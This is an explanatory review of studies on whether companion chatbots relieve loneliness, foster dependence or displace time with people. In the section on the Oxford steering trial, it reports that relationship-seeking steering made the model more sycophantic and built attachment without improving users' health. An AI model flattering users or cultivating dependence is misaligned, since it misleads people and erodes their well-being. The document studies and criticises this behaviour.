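Some evidence hints that lonelier people gain more. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a summary of a seminar on De Freitas's research, the benefit was greater the lonelier the person was. Stanford Social Innovation Review also reports that people who were lonelier beforehand felt relief after using the chatbot. These results call for caution because people who feel unusually lonely at one moment often feel better at the next whatever they do. The proper test is whether equally lonely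 people improve less without the chatbot.

Guingrich and Graziano identified a vulnerable group of 31 Replika users, who had more mental health problems, lower self-esteem and greater loneliness than the other 47. The vulnerable users reported no more effect on their social lives than the others did. This is mildly reassuring, but 31 people are too few to reveal a harm that affects one user in a hundred.

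The most direct evidence comes from a study in China of college students with severe loneliness, described by Hedrih (2025). Students who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than those who relied on standard psychological support, and they also became less socially anxious. If other researchers can reproduce these results, this would be a much bigger success than anything in the shorter trials, and it would mean that results from mildly lonely people are a poor guide to severely lonely ones. The findings may not apply to isolated pensioners, though, because even severely lonely students live among people their own age.

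For adults in general, Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, points to the opposite conclusion, but on only one of its two measures.

A useful trial for isolated people would compare a chatbot with a person as well as with nothing. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers telephoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and reduced their loneliness. Researchers could offer housebound people those calls, a companion chatbot, both, or their usual care. They would need to measure loneliness at various times during the day and again some weeks after the programme ended. If the calls worked better, as Li's results would suggest, a government would still have to work out how many callers it could afford and whether a chatbot is a decent substitute on days without a call.

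## Whether use becomes dependence

If a chat relieves loneliness for only a few hours, a lonely user has a reason to come back the next evening. People also return every evening to a book or a dog, so coming back isn't enough to show dependence. Emotional dependence means distress at losing the chatbot, or a felt need for it, that persists whether or not using it helps the person. To detect it, researchers have to measure how much people want the chatbot separately from how much it helps them.

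### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually rise and fall together, so people who stop enjoying a television series stop watching it. But wanting can persist after liking fades, so someone who has smoked for thirty years may get little pleasure from a cigarette and still go out in the rain to buy a packet.

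Wanting to use a chatbot more while enjoying it less is a warning sign, because enjoyment is one of the main ways people judge whether something is worth their time. People in this position may keep spending their evenings on the chatbot and get very little from it.

Happy marriages can follow a similar course, though. The early excitement wears off while the attachment deepens, and people don't think a couple are ill just because they would be devastated to lose each other. But the couple also come to understand and help each other more. So a study of dependence needs to measure what people get from the relationship as well as how they would feel about losing it.

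### How to turn a chatbot's warmth up and down

Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the paper on socioaffective alignment, tested whether a chatbot's manner can create such a gap. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the trial between April and June 2025. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

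The researchers varied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and shows that it is invested in them. A relationship-avoiding one is formal and impersonal.

To control this behaviour precisely, the researchers used a steering vector. Before a language model chooses its next word, it converts the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From these, a training procedure worked out one further list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding it at a middle layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely:

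numbers passed on = numbers the model computed + (setting × steering vector)

At a setting of +1, the software adds the whole vector, at −0.5 it subtracts half of it, and at 0 the model behaves as usual. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta lets anyone download and modify.

The researchers steered the model instead of giving it written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can override instructions by asking a chatbot to act more like a friend. When the researchers simulated such requests, the steered model hardly changed, while models given only instructions changed a lot. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking, and no less coherent, as the setting rose.

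Steering also made the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

### Four weeks of conversations

Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation, and 91% of those stayed to the end. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), a type of conversation (emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy), and a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions roughly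 a month later.

The table compares people who had relationship-seeking chatbots (settings above 0) with people who had relationship-avoiding ones (settings below 0). The first five measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference with relationship-seeking chatbots | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | Difference stayed about the same |
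| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, slightly faster with relationship-seeking chatbots |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, slightly faster with relationship-seeking chatbots |
| Likelihood of seeking AI company in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Compared at the end, allowing for scores at the start |
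| Social health | +0.04 SD, not significant | Compared at the end, allowing for scores at the start |

The liking faded, as the researchers had expected. At first, people found relationship-seeking chatbots much more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk by 62%. About half of the change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking chatbots, and the rest from people finding the cold ones more engaging. The relationship-seeking chatbots were still slightly more engaging at the end.

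The evidence on wanting is more mixed. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 2 points a week on average, but most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, along with a paid daily routine that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Losing the routine could explain much of the rise that all the groups shared. It can't explain why people with warm chatbots were 6 points sadder than people with cold ones, since everyone had the same pay and routine.

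The comparison with a marriage fails because people also felt less understood as the weeks went by. They became sadder about stopping while getting less of what usually makes a relationship worth keeping.

### Saying goodbye

People can misreport their feelings, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time but earned no extra pay. After four weeks, 44% chose to say goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the chatbot only once.

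Some of these goodbyes are probably politeness, because people often say please and thank you to machines. Politeness alone wouldn't explain why the rate was higher after a month, but the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so the groups may have differed. The coldest chatbot also received many goodbyes, and there was no significant difference overall between warm and cold settings. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

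### More warmth is not always more attachment

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked when the researchers turned the setting to about +0.5, and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims a childhood or gushes about its feelings may put people off in the same way.

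Commercial chatbots are fairly close to the peak. The researchers had another AI model score 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model behaved like the researchers' own model at a setting of about 0.28. Scores had been rising by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. If that continued, newer models would create more attachment until they became warm enough to put people off.

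A company that trains on users' ratings could reach this peak without intending to, because warm chatbots in this trial had their biggest advantage in the first conversation. Early ratings therefore overstate how much people will enjoy the warmth a month later. People also liked the cooler chatbots more over time, which suggests that a company would lose less by choosing a cooler manner than early ratings imply.

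Reliance also depended on the topic. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who debated policy, and the gap widened during the month. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, using its information or acting on its advice. The chatbot's warm manner added only 2.7 points.

Participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but its memory had very little effect on most outcomes. California and New York limit what a chatbot may remember about a minor. If legislators hope to prevent attachment this way, the evidence from adults suggests that limits on simulated feelings and claims of lived experience would do more. However, a month may be too short to show the effect of memory, since a chatbot has much more to remember after a year.

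The trial also changed what people believed about AI. Participants with warm chatbots rated them 14 points closer to the friend end of a scale from tool to friend, though on average people still placed their chatbot nearer the tool end. Those with warm chatbots were also 11 points more likely to say that AI systems in general seem conscious, and 5 points more likely to say that they really are.

### No gain in health, and no clear harm

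Warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. It didn't lead to better emotional or social health. The emotional health measure combined well-being, depression, anxiety and some questions about loneliness, while the social measure combined loneliness with contact with friends and family. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small effects, with a plausible range for emotional health of −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations.

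That result compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so it can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. To examine that, the researchers compared people who used a chatbot for a month with people who had only one session. Those who had emotional conversations for a month had about the same emotional health as the one-session group, while those who debated politics had slightly better emotional health, by 0.09 SD. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed out on more useful ways to spend the time. The comparison wasn't randomised, however, so it would be rash to recommend political debate as a way to improve emotional health.

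The trial gives critics of companion chatbots strong evidence that a warm manner makes users attached without improving their health. Its evidence of harm is weak, because the users who became more attached did not have detectably worse health at the end.

### What "one in 23" means

Averages can hide a minority who do badly, so the researchers also sorted participants according to whether their liking and wanting rose or fell:

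| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They call the combination of rising wanting and falling liking the dependency profile. It was more common with warm chatbots than cold ones, and the researchers express the difference as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one extra person to be affected. For warm chatbots the number was 23:

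1 ÷ 23 = 0.043, or about 4.3 percentage points

For people who had a warm chatbot *and* talked about emotional matters, compared with people who debated policy with a cold one, it was 11:

1 ÷ 11 = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points

These figures and the paper's odds ratios imply that the share of people with the profile rose from about 21% to 25% in the first comparison, and from about 18% to 27% in the second. The second result is more relevant to companion apps and more reliable. The first was only just significant, even with a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach.

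The profile is a statistical pattern rather than a diagnosis. It depends only on the direction of two trends, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly would fit it. About 18% of the people who spent a month debating policy with a cold chatbot fitted it, and it is hard to believe that so many were becoming dependent. Enjoyment ratings also started higher for warm chatbots, so they had more room to fall. Multiplying the extra 9 points by the number of people who use companion apps therefore wouldn't give the number of dependent users.

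### Choosing AI again

Dependence might also begin with a change in whom people turn to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather share it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of preference, for a five-minute text conversation. They ran the experiment once with GPT-4o and once with Claude Opus 4.6, and analysed data from 944 people who had shared an experience.

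Among people who had asked for an AI, those who got one rated the conversation higher than those who got a human. People who had wanted a human generally rated the AI no higher than a human, although they were somewhat more satisfied with the AI. A second AI model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic for both groups, so the difference seems to come from what people expected.

Of the people who had talked to an AI, 70% said they would choose AI for a future emotional conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The gap appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that choices about support are path-dependent, meaning that people become more likely to choose a kind of partner once they have experience with it.

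Among the people who went on to talk to an AI, about 68% had asked for AI beforehand, and the conversation raised that share only slightly. Among those who went on to talk to a human, the share who wanted AI fell from about 62% to 46%. Most of the final gap between the groups therefore came from people who talked to a human stranger and found it better than they had feared, particularly because the stranger was less judgemental than they had expected. If five minutes with a stranger can change people's minds, a preference for AI may be fairly easy to reverse.

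Shi and colleagues also report a further outcome from Fang and colleagues' month-long trial of 981 ChatGPT users, so this part isn't independent evidence alongside that trial. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77%. (People could choose both.)

In the new analysis, among people told to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT, the share who would choose AI rose by about 12 percentage points, and the share who would choose a human fell by about 10. Neither share changed much among people who discussed impersonal topics. Because the researchers had assigned the topics at random, the personal conversations probably caused the shift, at least among people who stayed in the study. The 981 who stayed were fewer than two in five of those who had enrolled, and people who found the daily chats tedious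 were presumably more likely to drop out.

A shift in preference would become dependence if people kept returning to an AI after it had stopped helping, which none of these studies measured. People in the shorter experiments found talking to an AI more supportive than they had expected, and it is sensible to return after revising a low opinion. Shi and colleagues also asked people what they would do, and didn't observe whom they turned to.

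### The heaviest users

OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT outside a trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than three million conversations, without anyone reading them, for signs of emotion such as seeking support or expressing affection. They concentrated on people who used voice mode unusually heavily and compared them with a random sample of others who used it.

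Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Most of the signs appeared in fewer than 1% of most people's conversations, if at all. They appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

Phang and colleagues followed heavy users for up to three months and found that for most people these signs stayed level or became less common. If heavy use normally led to dependence, one would expect the signs to become more common. They did increase for a small group, but the researchers couldn't tell whether, for example, a user confided more in ChatGPT because using it had made them dependent or because their mother was dying.

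In a survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, but only a minority of either group called it a friend. The survey appeared on the ChatGPT website and was optional, so the answers may not be typical.

In the paper's 981-person trial, the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most became more emotionally dependent on it, though this is only a correlation. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days.

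OpenAI has a stake in these findings, although no outside researcher could have examined so many private conversations. On this evidence, dependence is a problem for only a small group of ChatGPT users. The same may not be true of companion apps, whose users are more likely to have come looking for a relationship.

### Is it addiction?

Some users, including one of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed, call their habit an addiction. Several research teams have developed questionnaires to measure such addiction, but Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept.

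Psychiatry's main diagnostic manuals list very few addictions that don't involve a substance. Both the American manual and WHO's include gambling, and WHO's also includes video gaming, but neither includes chatbots. Under WHO's rules, a person has gaming disorder if they can't control their gaming, put it ahead of other interests and carry on despite the harm. The gaming must also seriously impair their life, normally for at least a year.

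None of the trials comes close to testing whether use becomes dependence. Kirk and colleagues limited people to one short conversation each weekday, so nobody had the chance to lose control of their use. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people could continue afterwards, and far more kept playing the word games than kept using Replika.

Some questionnaires set a low bar for dependence, which makes it harder to distinguish from ordinary reliance. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. A share that high probably includes a good deal of ordinary reliance. For example, someone who says they would struggle without ChatGPT may mean that they use it for spreadsheets.

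Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues are right to be sceptical of the label, but someone who wants to stop using a chatbot and can't has a problem even without a diagnosis. Formal recognition can also come late, as it did with gaming disorder, which the WHO recognised only after people had been playing video games for decades.

### Is it attachment?

De Freitas offers a different account. He argues that people form real attachments to companion chatbots, and that these have the four marks psychologists use to identify an attachment between people:

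- **Staying close.** The person wants to be near the other party. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.
- **Distress at separation.** Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they used, though less than a pet.
- **A safe haven.** The person turns to the other party for comfort, as lonely users do.
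- **A secure base.** The relationship gives the person the confidence to go out and do other things. De Freitas accepts that the evidence for this is the weakest of the four.

The evidence for the first two marks is fairly convincing for committed Replika users but much weaker for everyone who has tried the app, because people who never became attached have mostly stopped using it and don't appear in surveys of active users. The third doesn't distinguish an attachment from other sources of comfort, since people also turn to wine or a hot bath after a bad day. The missing evidence on the fourth matters because a secure base is much of what makes a human attachment good for people. If a chatbot doesn't provide one, people could cling to it and become no more confident.

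Researchers often conflate attachment and addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, quotes a definition of generative AI addiction as an "excessive attachment" that people find difficult to stop. Attachment and addiction can also explain the same event. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, many users grieved. De Freitas interprets their grief as distress at separation, while *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares it to withdrawal.

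One way to tell dependence from attachment is to ask whether a substitute would do. A smoker who can't get their usual brand will smoke another, but a different dog doesn't replace one that has died. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial, builds on this idea. It proposes that some people struggle to adapt to the loss of a particular AI relationship, even when an equally capable chatbot is available, and that this difficulty might predict lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. The proposal is untested, and the editorial doesn't present it as an established syndrome. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, found that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependence on companion AI as a clinical disorder.

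Losing access may be painful but useful for a user who is addicted, as it would be for a gambler whose local casino closes. But a user who is attached to one particular companion may feel bereaved if it is cut off, and a company or regulator that wanted to end the relationship would probably do less harm by doing so gradually.

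## Whether chatbots replace time with people

Someone can be attached to a chatbot and still see plenty of friends, but critics worry that this won't last. According to the displacement hypothesis, time and effort people put into a chatbot come out of their relationships with other people, leaving them lonelier or less happy. The main rival explanation is reverse causation, meaning that loneliness leads people to use chatbots more and the chatbot has no effect. Many supporters expect chatbots to give people the confidence to see others more.

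These explanations are compatible. One person could turn to a chatbot out of loneliness and become lonelier from using it, while the same chatbot helps someone else get out of the house.

Researchers once had the same worry about the internet. In 1998 a team led by the psychologist Robert Kraut reported that new users who went online more had become lonelier and talked less with their families. When the team followed up with many of the same people a few years later, most of the harm had disappeared. Kraut also co-wrote two of the chatbot studies described below.

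### How displacement would work

An hour with Character.AI has to replace an hour of something else, but not necessarily time with friends. Someone who chats from midnight to one is probably giving up sleep or television. If most Replika users have their long session just before going to sleep, as Kuyda says, the app may replace very little time with other people.

A chatbot could also change how much people want human relationships. Chen and Hiniker suggest that a companion that is always available and centred on the user's needs may make the compromises of human relationships feel less worthwhile. One of the young adults they interviewed had become less concerned with finding a human partner. This wouldn't require many hours of use, because even a short daily chat might change how appealing a date seems.

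Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots might also replace time with people even when they aren't used for companionship. People often ask each other for small favours, which lead to conversations. If a man asks ChatGPT how to make his mother's lentil soup instead of ringing her, they miss that conversation.

### What surveys can separate

A survey by the French research centre CRÉDOC (2026) found that 23% of people under 40 had an AI that served as psychological support, a friend or a lover, and that such use was associated with unhappiness and loneliness. Chatbots may contribute to both by replacing time with people, or unhappy and lonely people may be more likely to turn to chatbots. A one-off survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

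Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. The factors that mattered included neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use. But if chatbots cause people to lose friends, a statistical model that already accounts for the size of their social networks would understate the harm.

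Repeated surveys give better evidence. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. They asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, which covered conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. In any one survey, 26% to 30% had done so, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026).

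The researchers measured loneliness in two ways and tested both directions:

| | One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Broader measure of social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Did feeling lonely or disconnected predict more chatbot use later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more chatbot use predict feeling lonelier or less connected later? | Yes | No |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that she would expect chatbots to affect passing feelings of isolation first, because social connection is a more stable trait, close to a person's self-image. That is plausible, but using two measures also gave the researchers two chances to find an effect, and the answer to a single question can depend heavily on how someone feels that day. Folk and Dunn describe their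 analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

Both measures also concern feelings. Someone could see friends as often as before but feel more isolated, perhaps because the friends now seem less attentive than the chatbot. That would be a harm even though the person had lost no time with people.

As in any longitudinal study, other events could explain both the chatbot use and the loneliness. Folk and Dunn accounted for several, including relocations, breakups and new babies, but no questionnaire can cover every event that might matter, such as a best friend's move abroad.

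Surveys four months apart will also miss the connection if someone turns to a chatbot during a bad week and both the loneliness and the chatting end within a month. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

### A year with Character.AI

Folk and Dunn studied the general public, most of whom didn't use chatbots socially. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed 1,182 American adults who had used the companion app Character.AI for more than a month. About a year later, 439 of them answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using the app.

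The researchers measured how intensively people used the app by combining the time they spent on it with their answers to questions such as whether chatting had become part of their daily routine. They measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. In the second survey, they also asked how much time people spent with others in person each day.

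People who used Character.AI more intensively spent less time with others, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. To estimate how much lower well-being might be because of displacement, the researchers multiplied the two links:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 SD

The first number means that people whose use was one standard deviation (SD) higher spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person. The second means that each additional SD of time with others was associated with 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying them gives the difference in well-being associated with heavier use through less time with people.

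This is a very small effect, even if chatbots cause all of it. It would move a person from the middle of the group to just below it, with about 51% of people having higher well-being. The estimate is statistically significant, but hardly anyone would notice a change that small in their own life.

In-person time explained only about a quarter of the link between intensive chatbot use and lower well-being, although according to the paper's abstract, lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links between chatbot use and lower well-being. The link was −0.08 before the researchers accounted for in-person time and −0.06 afterwards. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, it went from −0.12 to −0.11. In the full group, the link was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment, but a result that was only just significant can lose significance after shrinking very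 slightly.

The timing of the questions is a more serious problem. The figures for later chatbot use, in-person time and well-being all come from the same survey. If people started using Character.AI more because they had lost touch with friends during the year, the calculation would give the same result. The researchers hadn't asked about in-person time in the first survey, so they couldn't tell whether it had fallen for anyone.

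After controlling for people's initial well-being and later chatbot use, they found no significant direct link between chatbot use in the first survey and well-being a year later. They also simulated chatbot use at points between the surveys by taking weighted averages of each person's two answers. The link with later well-being weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier answer. Reverse causation would produce this pattern, but so would a harm that fades soon after people cut back.

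Also, 63% of participants didn't answer the second survey, and most of these had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. If heavy users with high well-being were especially likely to drop out, the remaining sample would make heavy use look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard correction for dropout, but it can't fully compensate for unmeasured differences.

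### Asking people to talk to AI

In June 2026, De Freitas noted that the strongest studies of whether AI replaces human company, including Folk and Dunn's, had no comparison group without AI. Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial had such a group and found no effect on social health, but the trial was small.

A much larger French experiment came closer to a direct test. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) assigned half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

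The plan *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) set out the researchers' hypotheses in advance. If AI helped people manage their emotions, they might see more of their friends and eat fewer meals alone, but the opposite would happen if it became a comfortable substitute for people.

Meals are a useful measure because they are easy to count and people are likely to remember whom they ate with. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Les Malheurs du dîneur solitaire*, found that the number of lunches and dinners French people shared each week was strongly correlated with their life satisfaction and loneliness. This suggests that the count captures something important about their social lives, though it doesn't prove that sharing meals makes people happy.

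The results supported the view that chatbots replace time with people. People assigned to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the comparison group. They ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. They still rated the AI conversations as pleasant, which is a good reason not to judge companion chatbots by how much people enjoy them.

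These effects may be small. The plan was based on about 8,000 people finishing the experiment, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment of that size can reliably detect effects that matter very little to any one person, although small effects can add up across millions of people.

Participants had to have only one brief conversation a day, so the time it took probably wasn't what kept them from having dinner with others. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may reinforce grievances or keep people going over the same troubles, leaving them a little less inclined to go out or call somebody.

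But the experiment can't separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of participants spending a month thinking about their problems. They talked about their feelings, goals and concerns every day because the researchers had told them to. A comparison group that wrote about the same things in a diary would show whether the chatbot made the difference. The participants were also ordinary adults, not people who had sought out a companion.

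### Taking AI away

Zhao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Character.AI study, did the reverse. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

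The one-day group makes the comparison fairer. Everyone had agreed to give up AI in exchange for money and had to stop for at least a day, so the groups differed mainly in how long they stopped.

| Outcome | Difference after the longer break was assigned |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 SD |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD |
| Social support | +0.10 SD |
| Time spent working | No significant difference |
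| Mood and general well-being | No significant difference |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD |

The effect on loneliness is small, but it is better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys. The daily reports also support it, because the gap between the groups in how many people they interacted with widened during the break.

However, participants knew how long they had to abstain, and those who expected a break from AI to improve their social lives may have been more likely to notice pleasant time with people. The longer break also earned an $80 bonus, compared with about $6 for the single day, and 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the longer group. Adjusting for the uneven dropout gave similar results. Some people in the longer group used AI anyway, which probably made the measured effect smaller than that of a complete break.

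The evidence from the trial is mixed on how AI had been reducing contact with other people. If it had mainly been taking up time, the heaviest daily users should have gained the most from stopping, because they freed the most time. But the amount of daily use made no detectable difference. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did become less lonely than newer users, perhaps because they had come to rely on it for more things.

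Participants' accounts support more than one explanation. When the researchers asked the longer-break group how their social interactions had changed, about 8% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. About 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. The largest share, 42%, reported little or no change.

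The trial provides little evidence about companion chatbots. Productivity was the most common use for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The results are therefore evidence that general-purpose assistants displace some human contact even when people aren't looking for company.

It might underestimate what companion apps do, because a companion competes with friends more directly than an email-writing tool does. It might also be entirely misleading, because people who lose a companion they talk to every night may have nobody else to turn to, whereas people who lose help with spreadsheets can ask a colleague.

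### The missing experiment

To settle the question for existing companion users, researchers would need to recruit people who talk to a chatbot for company most days and randomly assign some of them to stop. The break should last longer than two weeks, perhaps eight, because reviving a neglected friendship takes time. A comparison group could stop for a day, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial.

The main explanations predict different results:

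| If chatbots mainly... | Time with people after stopping | Loneliness after stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Displace human company | Rises | Falls |
| Attract people who are already lonely, without changing much | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Comfort people who have nobody else | Stays the same | Rises |
| Help people build human relationships | Falls | Rises |

The researchers would have to ask how much time participants spent with other people before the break as well as during it, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do. They could count shared meals and send participants short questions at random times of day, so that the result didn't rest on people's general impressions of their social lives. They should also report results separately for people with and without close friends, because a chatbot can reduce time with close friends only for people who have them.

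Blocking only companion apps wouldn't be enough, since a Replika user could ask ChatGPT to play the same character. But if every AI tool were blocked, any change might come from losing help with work. Researchers could instead give everyone in the longer group a restricted assistant that can edit a letter but won't hold a personal conversation, similar to the limited chatbot in De Freitas and colleagues' loneliness experiments.

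Losing a companion chatbot may itself cause distress. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the effects may depend on the relationship and on how it is disrupted. If users grieved for the first fortnight, researchers running a short trial could mistake that grief for proof that the chatbot had been good for them. Researchers should therefore keep measuring until the early distress has had time to pass, and could assign another group to cut down gradually. They would also need to exclude people at risk of suicide, let anyone withdraw, and make sure each companion was still available afterwards with its memories intact.

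The trial would have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a simple comparison of two equal groups needs about:

people in each group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ effect in SD)²

Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, like the one Zhao and colleagues found, would require nearly 1,600 people in each group. Measuring loneliness before the break would reduce that number, because researchers could adjust for each person's starting level.

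Recruitment may be the hardest part of a study that pays people to stop using chatbots. The most attached users, whom critics worry about most, would be the least willing to stop, even for $40 a week. Researchers could offer larger payments, but they should also record who refuses and compare those people's chatbot use and loneliness with everyone else's.

A trial that asks people to stop using chatbots could also miss harm done since they started. If someone's friendships lapsed over two years, eight weeks without a chatbot may not bring them back. A second experiment could follow people who are considering a companion app but haven't signed up. Researchers could offer a random half of them a free one-year subscription, then compare how often the two groups saw friends and family over that year. The groups would need to be larger still, because some people would sign up without the offer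 and some who received it would lose interest.

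## Who benefits and who is harmed

Most average effects in the trials so far are small or close to zero. Chatbots may have little effect on anyone, or they may help some people and harm others about equally, as the interviews by Pang and colleagues suggested.

Suppose a chatbot improves well-being by 0.1 SD for people with close friends and worsens it by 0.1 SD for people without any. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the average effect would be zero. For an 80% chance of detecting the split, the researchers would need about:

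people in the trial = 16 × (2.8 ÷ gap between the two effects in SD)²

The gap here is 0.2, so a trial would need about 3,100 people to detect it. Of the trials described so far, only the French one, with 12,365 participants, was clearly large enough. The others could easily have missed opposite effects of this size. Most of the evidence on who gains and who loses therefore comes from surveys that compare different kinds of users at one point in time.

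### Character.AI users with and without friends

The best-known of these surveys, by a Stanford team that included Zhang, Zhao and Hancock, covered 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. About 240 of them also donated their chats. Some of the team also ran the one-year follow-up of Character.AI users.

People's stated motives for using companion chatbots were a poor guide to how they used them. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a university summary, reports that just under 12% named companionship as their main reason. But slightly over half described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner, and more than 80% of the donated chats involved seeking emotional or social support. The 80% figure could be too high, since donors may have picked which chats to share.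 The 12% figure could also understate how many people used the chatbots for companionship, because those who signed up for entertainment and stayed for the company could give only one main reason.

People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being than people who used it just as intensively for other reasons. People with fewer confidants were also more likely to use it for companionship. Both findings are only correlations.

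The summary also says that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks. The study's own figures point the other way. Across all kinds of use, they imply that:

link between intensity of use and well-being = 0.25 − 0.11 × size of network

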